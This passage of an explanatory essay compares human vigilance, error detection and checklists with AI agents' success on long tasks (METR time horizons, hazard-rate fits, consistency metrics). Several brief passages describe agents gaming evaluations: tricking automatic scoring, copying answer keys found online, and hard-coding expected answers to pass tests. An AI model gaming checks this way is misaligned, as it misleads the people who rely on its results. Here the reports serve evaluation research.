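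People watching for signals may report fewer over time because they get worse at telling signals from noise, or because they become less willing to report doubtful ones. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of debate over which explanation is right. Reviews in the 1970s mostly attributed the decline to growing caution. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that the ability to tell signals from noise usually fell as well.

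Thomson and colleagues later pointed out a flaw in many of these tests. The watchers made almost no false reports even at the start. If they then became more cautious, their false reports could hardly fall, so only their correct reports dropped, which the standard formula treats as lost ability. Thomson's team asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and included some words for other animals to prompt false reports. When they compared only those two kinds of word, they still found growing caution but no loss of ability. Klein and Feltmate accept the flaw but think that concluding ability never falls goes too far. People may also stop attending for a few seconds at a time.

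Caution is a particular problem for people who check for rare errors. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays containing a signal from 2% to 36%, and people caught a smaller proportion of the signals when signals were rarer. A colleague who checks a very careful technician's work rarely finds an error, so he may miss more than the 10% of errors assumed in the pump job.

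Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection with a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the session, or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. They also report Broadbent's conclusion that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view instead of appearing briefly.

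Most skilled work is more like these protected conditions than like the clock test. A surgeon or an electrician changes activity every few minutes and sees the results of each action, and much of what matters stays in view until someone deals with it. The clock test is a better guide to the work of someone who only monitors, such as the pilot monitoring on a long flight.

### Long duty and lost sleep

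In a 1997 experiment, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid kept 40 people awake and tested their hand-eye coordination, then tested it again after they drank alcohol. After 17 hours awake, people did about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries. After 24 hours, they did about as badly as at 0.10%.

Smaller losses of sleep add up. In 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues reported an experiment in which 48 people either slept at most four, six or eight hours a night for two weeks or went three nights without sleep. The researchers used the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a button as soon as a timer appears and a response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. After two weeks on six hours a night or less, people performed as badly as those who had gone up to two nights without sleep. They were also poor judges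 of their own condition, since their ratings of sleepiness rose much less than their lapses did.

Breaks help with physical work too. At a British car plant, Philip Tucker and colleagues found about twice as many injuries in the half hour before a break as in the half hour after one. The study was observational, but its result fits Mackworth's finding that a break restores performance.

It is less clear that shorter shifts make real work safer. In 2004, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reported a randomized trial in a Boston hospital's intensive care units. Junior doctors on the traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, made 36% more serious errors than those on a schedule without such shifts. Landrigan's larger trial in six children's intensive care units, reported in 2020, found the opposite. Doctors who worked no such long shifts made 97 serious errors per 1,000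 patient-days, compared with 79 for those who did.

The likely reason is workload. In the 2020 trial, doctors on the shorter shifts looked after more patients each, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this. The hospitals had reduced fatigue but also used up the spare time in which a doctor can notice something odd and look again. The adjustment is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, because nobody assigned the number of patients at random.

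### How people catch their own errors

Rested people still make errors, and they repair most of them before anyone else notices. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen divided performance into three levels, which the British psychologist James Reason used to classify errors. A skill-based error is a slip or lapse in a practised action, such as typing the wrong digit. A rule-based error applies the wrong rule to a familiar kind of problem. A knowledge-based error occurs when someone has no rule to follow and reasons wrongly. In *Human Error* (1990), Reason compared studies by Carl Allwood, Antonio Rizzo and others in which people solved problems or worked with computer systems.

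| Level of error | Share of all errors | Share that people detected themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 61% | 86% |
| Rule-based | 27% | 73% |
| Knowledge-based | 11% | 70% |

The averages hide a lot of variation. *Human Error Types*, an unsigned set of notes, puts the skill-based share of errors at 75% to 95%. The notes also point out that people perform far more skill-based actions than any other kind, so a given piece of knowledge-based reasoning is much more likely to go wrong than a given practised action.

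The rows together imply that people detected about 81% of their errors. If a worker has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, detects errors at that rate and repairs every one he detects, a 100-step job would succeed 83% of the time, compared with 37% without repair.

People do worse on unfamiliar reasoning. *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982) found that people detected only 25 of their 56 errors. At that detection rate, the 100-step job would succeed 57% of the time. About half of the detected errors were computational, and people most often noticed them because a calculation gave an extreme value. Instructions to check each substep eliminated nine errors.

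An extreme value is a useful clue because the solver already has some idea of what the answer should look like. But if the solver chose the wrong statistical test and calculated it correctly, the answer may look reasonable. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason making a similar point about mistakes, his word for errors in which the plan is inadequate. He says they can go unnoticed for long periods, and even after someone points one out, people may disagree about whether it was a mistake. The Halden crews who trusted a false gauge made this kind of mistake.

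*Detection of Everyday Errors* sorts nearly 600 slips and mistakes from a diary study by how people noticed them. Some noticed the wrong action while they were doing it, and others noticed an unexpected result. In other cases, something in the environment kept them from continuing, as when a key will not turn in the wrong door. A diary study cannot measure the detection rate because people cannot record errors they never notice.

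Pilots interviewed for the ATSB, the Australian transport safety investigator, said they kept a mental model of the flight, scanned the instruments systematically and looked for differences between the model and the readings. They also said they monitored themselves. These are pilots' beliefs about what they do, not results from a controlled test. Van Dongen's sleep study also suggests that self-monitoring is least reliable when people most need it.

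### What checklists add

A checklist makes people look for omissions they might otherwise miss. The best-known test is reported in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009). Eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a 19-item list from the World Health Organization. The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room, and confirms aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the sponge count.

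Haynes and colleagues compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 afterwards. Major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Teams still left out many steps. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34% to only 57%.

Preventing omissions explains the results at some hospitals better than at others. At one, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the list worked by preventing omissions. But another hospital already carried out all six measures for 94% of patients and did not improve on that figure, yet its complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this, since the list also made people introduce themselves and discuss the operation. So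 could other changes at the hospital, or staff taking more care because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result, but the list also makes colleagues observe one another, which could have led them to take more care.

Ontario made its hospitals report publicly on checklist use from 2010, which allowed a much larger comparison. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted risk of death was 0.71% in the three months before a hospital adopted a checklist and 0.65% in the three months after. Complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The figures for deaths are compatible with no benefit or with a fall of nearly a fifth, but not with the halving that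 Haynes and colleagues saw.

Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, argued that many Ontario teams had probably ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes him as saying the checklist "was not actually used". Hospitals reported about 98% compliance. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* cites a British study in which observers put compliance before surgery at 55%. The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t* compares the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug.

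Urbach and colleagues answer that critics accepted the same before-and-after design when it gave a welcome result. They also think the original effect was implausibly large, because it exceeded the combined benefit of the items on the checklist, and earlier estimates suggested that perfect care could prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Many of the items were already standard practice in Canada. Studies that count only patients whose teams completed the checklist are also biased, because teams tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die.

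The two studies conflict less over deaths than their headline results suggest. In the high-income hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. The studies conflict more over complications, which fell by about a third in the same hospitals. Part of that difference may come from how complications were counted. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario* (2014), the original report of the Canadian study, took them from administrative records, whereas each of the eight hospitals in the Haynes study had a trained full-time data collector.

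A Norwegian trial avoids some of these problems. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical units in two hospitals one after another, in random order, and compared units that had it with units that did not yet. Complications fell from about 20% of operations to about 12%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant.

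Reviews of the wider literature do not settle the matter. Three meta-analyses all associated the list with fewer deaths and complications, but González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, rated confidence in all three as critically low, mainly because of weaknesses in their methods and in the studies they pooled. The Norwegian trial is the best reason to believe that a checklist can reduce complications when teams use it properly, but the Ontario result is a good reason not to assume that ordering people to use one will have the same effect.

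### When a second person checks

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dangerous drug. In a 1992 Australian trial, wards for elderly patients alternated between using one nurse and two. There were 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of about 29%. In THERP's terms, the second nurse missed 71% of the errors, which is worse than the 55% missed by the pump job's checker at high dependence.

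A check can do better when the error is easy to see. In a simulation published in 2018, Amy Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to check a drug singly or together. They planted two errors, a wrong vial and a wrong dose for the patient's weight. All 21 pairs who checked together caught the wrong vial, compared with 12 of 22 nurses who checked alone. Only 7 of the 21 pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with 2 of the 22 nurses. A nurse can catch the wrong vial by reading the label, but catching the wrong dose requires redoing the calculation instead of agreeing with it.

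In practice, few checks are independent. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these. In 93% of those, the first nurse told the second what to expect, for example by reading out the dose she had worked out, and only 36 checks were independent. Errors were about as common when the second nurse had been told what to expect as when the check was incomplete or skipped. The study was observational, and nurses may have checked more carefully when a dose looked risky, which would hide some of the benefit. It included too few independent checks to show how well they work.

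Sharing responsibility may also make each person less careful. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had people fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong advice or failed to report a problem. Two-person crews made about as many errors as people flying alone.

### Pauses, written records, handovers and asking for help

An interruption restores the attention of someone keeping watch, but it can make someone working through a sequence of steps lose their place. When Westbrook and colleagues observed 98 nurses giving drugs, each interruption was associated with about 12% more procedural failures and about 13% more clinical errors. In laboratory experiments at NASA, Rahul Dodhia and Key Dismukes interrupted people partway through sets of questions. Participants often forgot to return to the unfinished set, but less often if they had a few seconds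 before the new task began.

A pause at a natural boundary avoids most of the harm of interrupting a task, which is why the surgical checklist stops the team before the incision. A written record of the last completed step helps for the same reason, since the worker doesn't have to remember where he was. A checker can also compare the record with the state of the equipment.

Handovers also break the sequence, because the person who knows what has happened goes home. Amy Starmer and colleagues trained junior doctors at nine children's hospitals to pass on information about each patient in a fixed order, with a written summary, and to have the incoming doctor repeat the main points. They reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Like the eight-hospital checklist study, this was a before-and-after study without a comparison group, so the same doubts apply.

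The MERIT study, published in 2005, tested a system for asking for help. Researchers randomly chose 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to set up emergency teams that any member of staff could call if a patient showed certain warning signs. Staff in those hospitals called for emergency help almost three times as often as staff in the others. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 5.9 in the other hospitals, a difference that could easily be chance. Staff often failed to call even when a patient had the warning signs, and being allowed to call is of limited use to staff who have not realized that anything is wrong.

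### High-reliability organizations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organizations. They spent long periods with the crews of US aircraft carriers, with air traffic controllers and at a nuclear power station, and described how these organizations worked rather than running experiments.

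They found that when aircraft are landing on a carrier, the person who knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. Jobs overlap, so several people listen to the same radio traffic and can notice a colleague's error. The ship carries more people than it would need if nothing went wrong. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who worked with the group, told of a sailor who reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine could suck it in. The commander sent all the aircraft in the air to bases on land while the crew searched. The next day the ship held a ceremony to commend the sailor for speaking up.

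The story shows how an organization can make it worthwhile for people to report their own errors, but it can't show how many accidents this prevents. The researchers chose organizations for their good safety records and did not compare them with similar organizations that had bad ones. Carriers also have generous budgets and constant training, either of which might explain their safety.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made a more direct challenge in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The US military controlled its nuclear weapons with overlapping safeguards and strict discipline, and had never detonated one by accident. In its records, Sagan found a series of false warnings and near-accidents, some of them caused by the safeguards. He later argued that adding guards or backups can make people less vigilant, because they expect someone else to catch the problem.

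## How agents' success falls as tasks get longer

Mackworth measured how a person's detection rate fell over a two-hour session, while the best-known measurements of AI agents compare success on separate tasks of different lengths. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives an agent many tasks that take a skilled person anywhere from minutes to hours and records how often the agent succeeds at each length.

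### Timing the tasks on people

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an agent completes with 50% success. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes how it measures task length. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own test runs.

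The agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the automatic scoring, and rescore them. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^b),

where t is the length of the task, T50 is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

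A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. METR finds that agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. The tasks must also be hard to split up, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported from METR's evaluation that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had horizons of 137 and 25 minutes. These numbers depend somewhat on which tasks are used, but when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January 2026, most of the new horizons lay within the old margins of error.

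By May 2026 that set of tasks had also become too easy for the best agents. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. This is probably because an agent that solves nearly every task fails too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

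METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. This is presumably the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure.

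METR's original tasks are cleaner than most jobs, because they have complete instructions and a program can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the 80% horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The shape of METR's curve is therefore evidence about well-specified technical tasks, and the curve for other work may look different.

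### A constant chance of failing

In May 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Success then falls as

P(success) = 2^(−t/T50).

This is the formula p^N with N counting minutes instead of steps, and the 50% horizon becomes a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Ord thought this explained why an agent that can do one day's work cannot do two days' work by taking it one day at a time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

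A single number then determines the whole curve, so the 80% horizon must be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes and METR's is 15, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. For GPT-5 the difference is larger, with a prediction of 44 minutes against METR's 25. However, METR takes its 80% horizon from a fitted curve, so the comparison is partly between two curves.

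Ord argued that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also noticed that people did not follow the curve. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

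### A chance of failing that declines

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds one number to Ord's formula, the shape k:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises with time, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so most failures come early. Hamilton estimated k to be about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading agents and 0.37 for people.

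Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026). He accepts that a formula with an extra number will always fit at least as well, but he was convinced because k was statistically significantly below 1 for every model. He takes a k of about 0.6 as typical for agents.

The difference is small near the 50% horizon and very large away from it. These are the results for a 50% horizon of 60 minutes:

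| Shape k | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 240-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 6% |
| 0.9 | 33 seconds | 17 minutes | 9% |
| 0.6 | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.04 seconds | 3 minutes | 31% |

With a lower k, agents do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than a constant failure rate would predict. Someone who assumed a constant rate would be too pessimistic about a four-hour job and would greatly overestimate the longest job the agent can be trusted with. If a current agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 99% horizon is about 35 minutes under a constant rate but about 2 minutes with a k of 0.6.

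As models have improved, k has hardly changed. The gains have come from changes in the fit's other parameter, which lower the hazard rate at every point of a task. Newer agents thus follow roughly the same curve, stretched over longer tasks. Ord was puzzled by the results for Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A lower k would produce that pattern, but Hamilton's estimate of the model's k was similar to those for other models. Ord suspects noise, because there is little data on any single model.

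### The ends of the curve

Ord's change of view and Hamilton's fit don't show that the Weibull curve is the right one. METR's logistic curve also has two adjustable parameters and also implies that most failures come early. Ord reports that the two curves fit about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead. They are close for tasks of middling length, where the data are, but differ for very short and very long tasks.

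METR's two published figures for GPT-5, 50% success at 137 minutes and 80% at 25 minutes, are enough to show the disagreement. The second and third curves below pass through both points, but the first can match only the 50% figure.

| Curve | 99% horizon | Success on a 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2 minutes | 5% |
| Weibull | 14 seconds | 16% |
| Logistic | 29 seconds | 23% |

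The Weibull and logistic curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of two, even when both curves match the two published points. Ord reports a larger gap when the curves are fitted to METR's data, and the Weibull 99% horizon is then a twentieth of the logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

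The human row in the first table is a reason to doubt the Weibull curve for very short tasks. The curve implies that skilled professionals fail 1% of tasks lasting a twenty-fifth of a second, but no such task exists. That figure comes entirely from extrapolating the curve far below the task lengths it was meant to describe. The agents' 3 seconds comes from the same kind of extrapolation and deserves similar caution.

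METR does not publish 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would require many more tasks, that these would have to be very short, and that the results would be much more sensitive to its methods and to any broken task. One broken task in a hundred barely affects the failure rate when agents fail half the time, but it can account for every failure when they fail 1% of the time. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow along a similar trend, because its 50% and 80% horizons have done so. From that trend, a user could estimate how fast the 99% horizon is growing, but not how long it is.

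### Whether a falling rate means that agents repair their mistakes

The hazard rate may fall because agents correct their errors. An agent that gets through the early part of a task has presumably understood it, and may then repair its slips as it goes. If so, the lower human k would mean that people are better at repair, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. In the same paper, he pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve.

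Suppose an agent never repairs its mistakes and its hazard rate is constant within each task. Its half-life is four hours on easy tasks and 20 minutes on hard ones. If half the tasks of each length are easy, the agent succeeds at 84% of the easy one-hour tasks and 12.5% of the hard ones, or 48% overall. At four hours it succeeds at half the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 25% overall. A single constant hazard rate that matched the one-hour result would predict about 5% at four hours. The hazard rate appears to fall only because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones.

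METR's results suggest that this mixing is substantial. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had had an even chance on every task, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. Tasks of similar length clearly differ a great deal in how hard they are for the agent, so a user who knows only how long a task takes is missing much of what determines whether the agent will succeed.

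The human curve may have the same problem for two reasons, because it mixes people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty. Ord noted that even if each person had a constant hazard rate, the group's rate would not be constant. Reason's comparison of error studies showed that people catch most of their own slips, but METR's curve is weak evidence of this.

METR's data also don't track individual runs over time. The success rate at four hours comes from different tasks than the rate at one hour, and the curve doesn't show when a failed run went wrong. A four-hour task counts as failed whether the agent misread the instructions in the first minute or saved the result in the wrong place in the last.

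Measuring the hazard rate inside a run is harder. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that someone has to decide whether each step succeeded, which may depend on what happens later, and that only runs that haven't yet failed are informative. At a hazard rate of 1% per step, about 370 of 1,000 runs remain by step 100 and fewer than 10 by step 500, so data are scarcest late in long tasks, where the hazard rate matters most.

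### A study that found the opposite

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that success falls faster with length than a constant rate predicts. Its benchmark has 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally by how long they take a human: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to two hours) and very long (two hours or more). Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times under each of two set-ups, for 23,392 runs in total. In the simpler set-up, the average success rate on a single attempt fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones.

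To test for a constant failure rate, the paper treats a medium task as twice as long as a short one and a long task as four times as long. A model's success rate on medium tasks should then be its success rate on short tasks squared, and its rate on long tasks should be the short-task rate to the fourth power. The paper reports this test for two results. Mistral Nemo was predicted to succeed at 29% of medium tasks but succeeded at 12%. Qwen3 30B was predicted to succeed at 33% of long tasks but succeeded at 22%.

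The same test can be run on all ten models, using the success rates they publish:

| Model | Short tasks, observed | Medium tasks, predicted | Medium tasks, observed | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 90% | 81% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 88% | 96% | 78% | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 88% | 94% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 86% | 93% | 74% | 85% |
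| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 65% | 60% | 43% | 44% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 57% | 48% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 44% | 31% | 37% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 54% | 53% | 30% | 63% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 29% | 12% | 8% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 6% | 9% | 0.4% | 2% |

On medium tasks, five of the ten models did worse than a constant rate predicts, four did better and one matched the prediction. On long tasks, eight did better, including Mistral Nemo. On very long tasks, all ten did better if those tasks are counted as eight times as long as short ones. The two printed results are therefore not typical, and the claim that most models' success falls faster than a constant rate predicts does not hold beyond medium tasks.

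The multipliers also understate the differences in length. A short task takes a person at most 5 minutes and a long task at least 30, so the ratio is at least six. If the failure rate per human minute were constant, Qwen3 30B would succeed at no more than 19% of long tasks and GLM-4.5 Air at no more than 73%. They succeeded at 22% and 79%. Those two gaps are within sampling error, but the other eight models also exceeded their limits, most by a wide margin. A constant rate would explain Mistral Nemo's poor result on medium tasks if those tasks were about 3.4 times as long as the short ones, which is easily possible given the ranges.

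When task length is measured by the time a human needs, these results resemble METR's, with success falling more slowly than a constant failure rate implies. As with METR's results, the cause is uncertain because the tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. The average success rate rose between long and very long tasks, which could not happen if length alone made tasks harder.

In some cases the type of work mattered more than its length. Khanal and colleagues also scored agents with partial credit for completed subtasks, and the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for short tasks to 0.44 for very long ones, while on document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. People presumably spend much of a document task reading, which an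 agent does quickly. If errors happen per step, the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many chances the agent has to make one.

Some failures on long tasks may also come from the test's stopping rules. The harness stopped any run that passed a fixed number of steps, used more than 120,000 tokens of input, or repeated the same tool call three times within six steps. A slow run that would eventually have succeeded therefore counts as a failure, and slow runs are more common on long tasks.

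### Correlated errors as an explanation

Khanal and colleagues attribute the fast decline to correlated errors, arguing that an agent tends to stick to a wrong hypothesis once it has formed one. That may be true, but it cannot lower the success rate below p^N, where p is the chance that a step succeeds if no earlier step has failed. The formula already assumes that one error ends the job, so an agent that never recovers matches it and an agent that sometimes recovers does better.

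Their appendix offers a mathematical argument as well. If each of T steps fails with probability ε and failures are positively correlated with strength ρ, they claim that the chance of no failure is at most

exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2),

which falls faster than the independent case. A two-step job disproves this. Suppose one coin toss decides both steps, so that both succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Then ε is 0.5 and ρ is 1, and the claimed maximum is 0.29. The true chance of success is 0.5. The argument correctly observes that correlation makes the number of errors per run more variable. But bunching the errors together also leaves more runs with none, as it did in the chain of valves.

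Lin and colleagues give the correct result. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

They prove that, for any number of steps, multiplying the step success rates gives too low an estimate of the task's success rate whenever success on all earlier steps makes the next step more likely to succeed.

They also looked for this effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by typing commands. In both models they analysed, a step was more likely to succeed when every earlier step had succeeded. After the first few steps, multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated how many runs were still free of errors. In a second experiment, with chains of quiz questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and they treat that result as no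 more than a hypothesis. The proof assumes that nobody repairs a failed step. If an agent can retry, some runs with errors still succeed, so the product underestimates the true success rate by even more.

Khanal and colleagues also found that runs on longer tasks more often ended before the agent had completed the first subtask. The share of such runs rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. They call this a fingerprint of correlation between steps. But they divided every task into three to six subtasks regardless of length, so the first subtask of a two-hour job is usually much bigger than that of a five-minute job. Agents could therefore fail on the longer job's first subtask more often even without correlation between steps.

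If success on some kind of task did fall faster than a constant hazard rate predicts, there would be two other possible explanations. The hazard rate could rise as the trajectory grows, or the steps could be negatively correlated, so that success at one step makes a later failure more likely. Lin and colleagues' proof includes an example of negative correlation in which two steps each succeed half the time, but the second fails whenever the first succeeds. The product of the success rates is 25%, but the job never succeeds. An agent might, for instance, make a failing test pass by hard-coding the expected answer, and so break the next feature that relies on the real calculation. In such cases the product of the step success rates is too optimistic. Multiplying an agent's own statements of confidence is also unsafe, since these may be too high at every step, and positive correlation does not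 correct for that.

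## How agents behave when the same task is repeated or reworded

METR had agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly and found that an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, and how much an agent's success changes when someone rewords the task or a tool breaks. The study comes from Princeton University and appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference.

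Rabanser and colleagues take four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other safety-critical industries. Consistency means that the system behaves the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means that it keeps working when conditions get worse. Predictability means that it can tell when it is likely to fail, and safety means that its failures do limited harm. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet fit agents, because nobody has agreed what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet or under what conditions it will work. They therefore measure separate aspects of behaviour with twelve metrics.

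### Five runs, five rewordings and some broken tools

The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. An answer must match the correct one exactly. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and deals with a customer played by another language model. It succeeds if the bookings database ends up in the right state. The study uses 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

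Each agent attempted each task five times with the same instructions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero. Results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding differences and server load. They then repeated the tasks with one kind of change at a time:

- GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction in five ways, imitating real users with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
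- A program made tool calls fail at random, with timeouts and server errors, at a nominal rate of 20%.
- Tools returned the same data in a different format, for example "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

After finishing a task, the agent reread its own record of the run and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

An audit of the GAIA software found faults that would have distorted the results. Agents could open a file that contained the right answer, and many had found copies of the answer key online. An agent that copies answers looks both accurate and consistent. Agents also failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing, and failing a task all five times counts as perfect consistency. The researchers fixed these faults before the final results.

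### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs on a task in which the agent succeeded. An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64 on that task. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The formula equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and the chance that two independent runs disagree is 2p(1 − p), so the score falls as disagreement rises.

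Two agents with the same accuracy can behave differently when a task is repeated. For example, two hypothetical agents each succeed in 80% of their runs on 100 tasks. Agent A always succeeds at the same 80 tasks and always fails at the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Success at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
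| Success in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency, given many runs | 1 | 0.36 |

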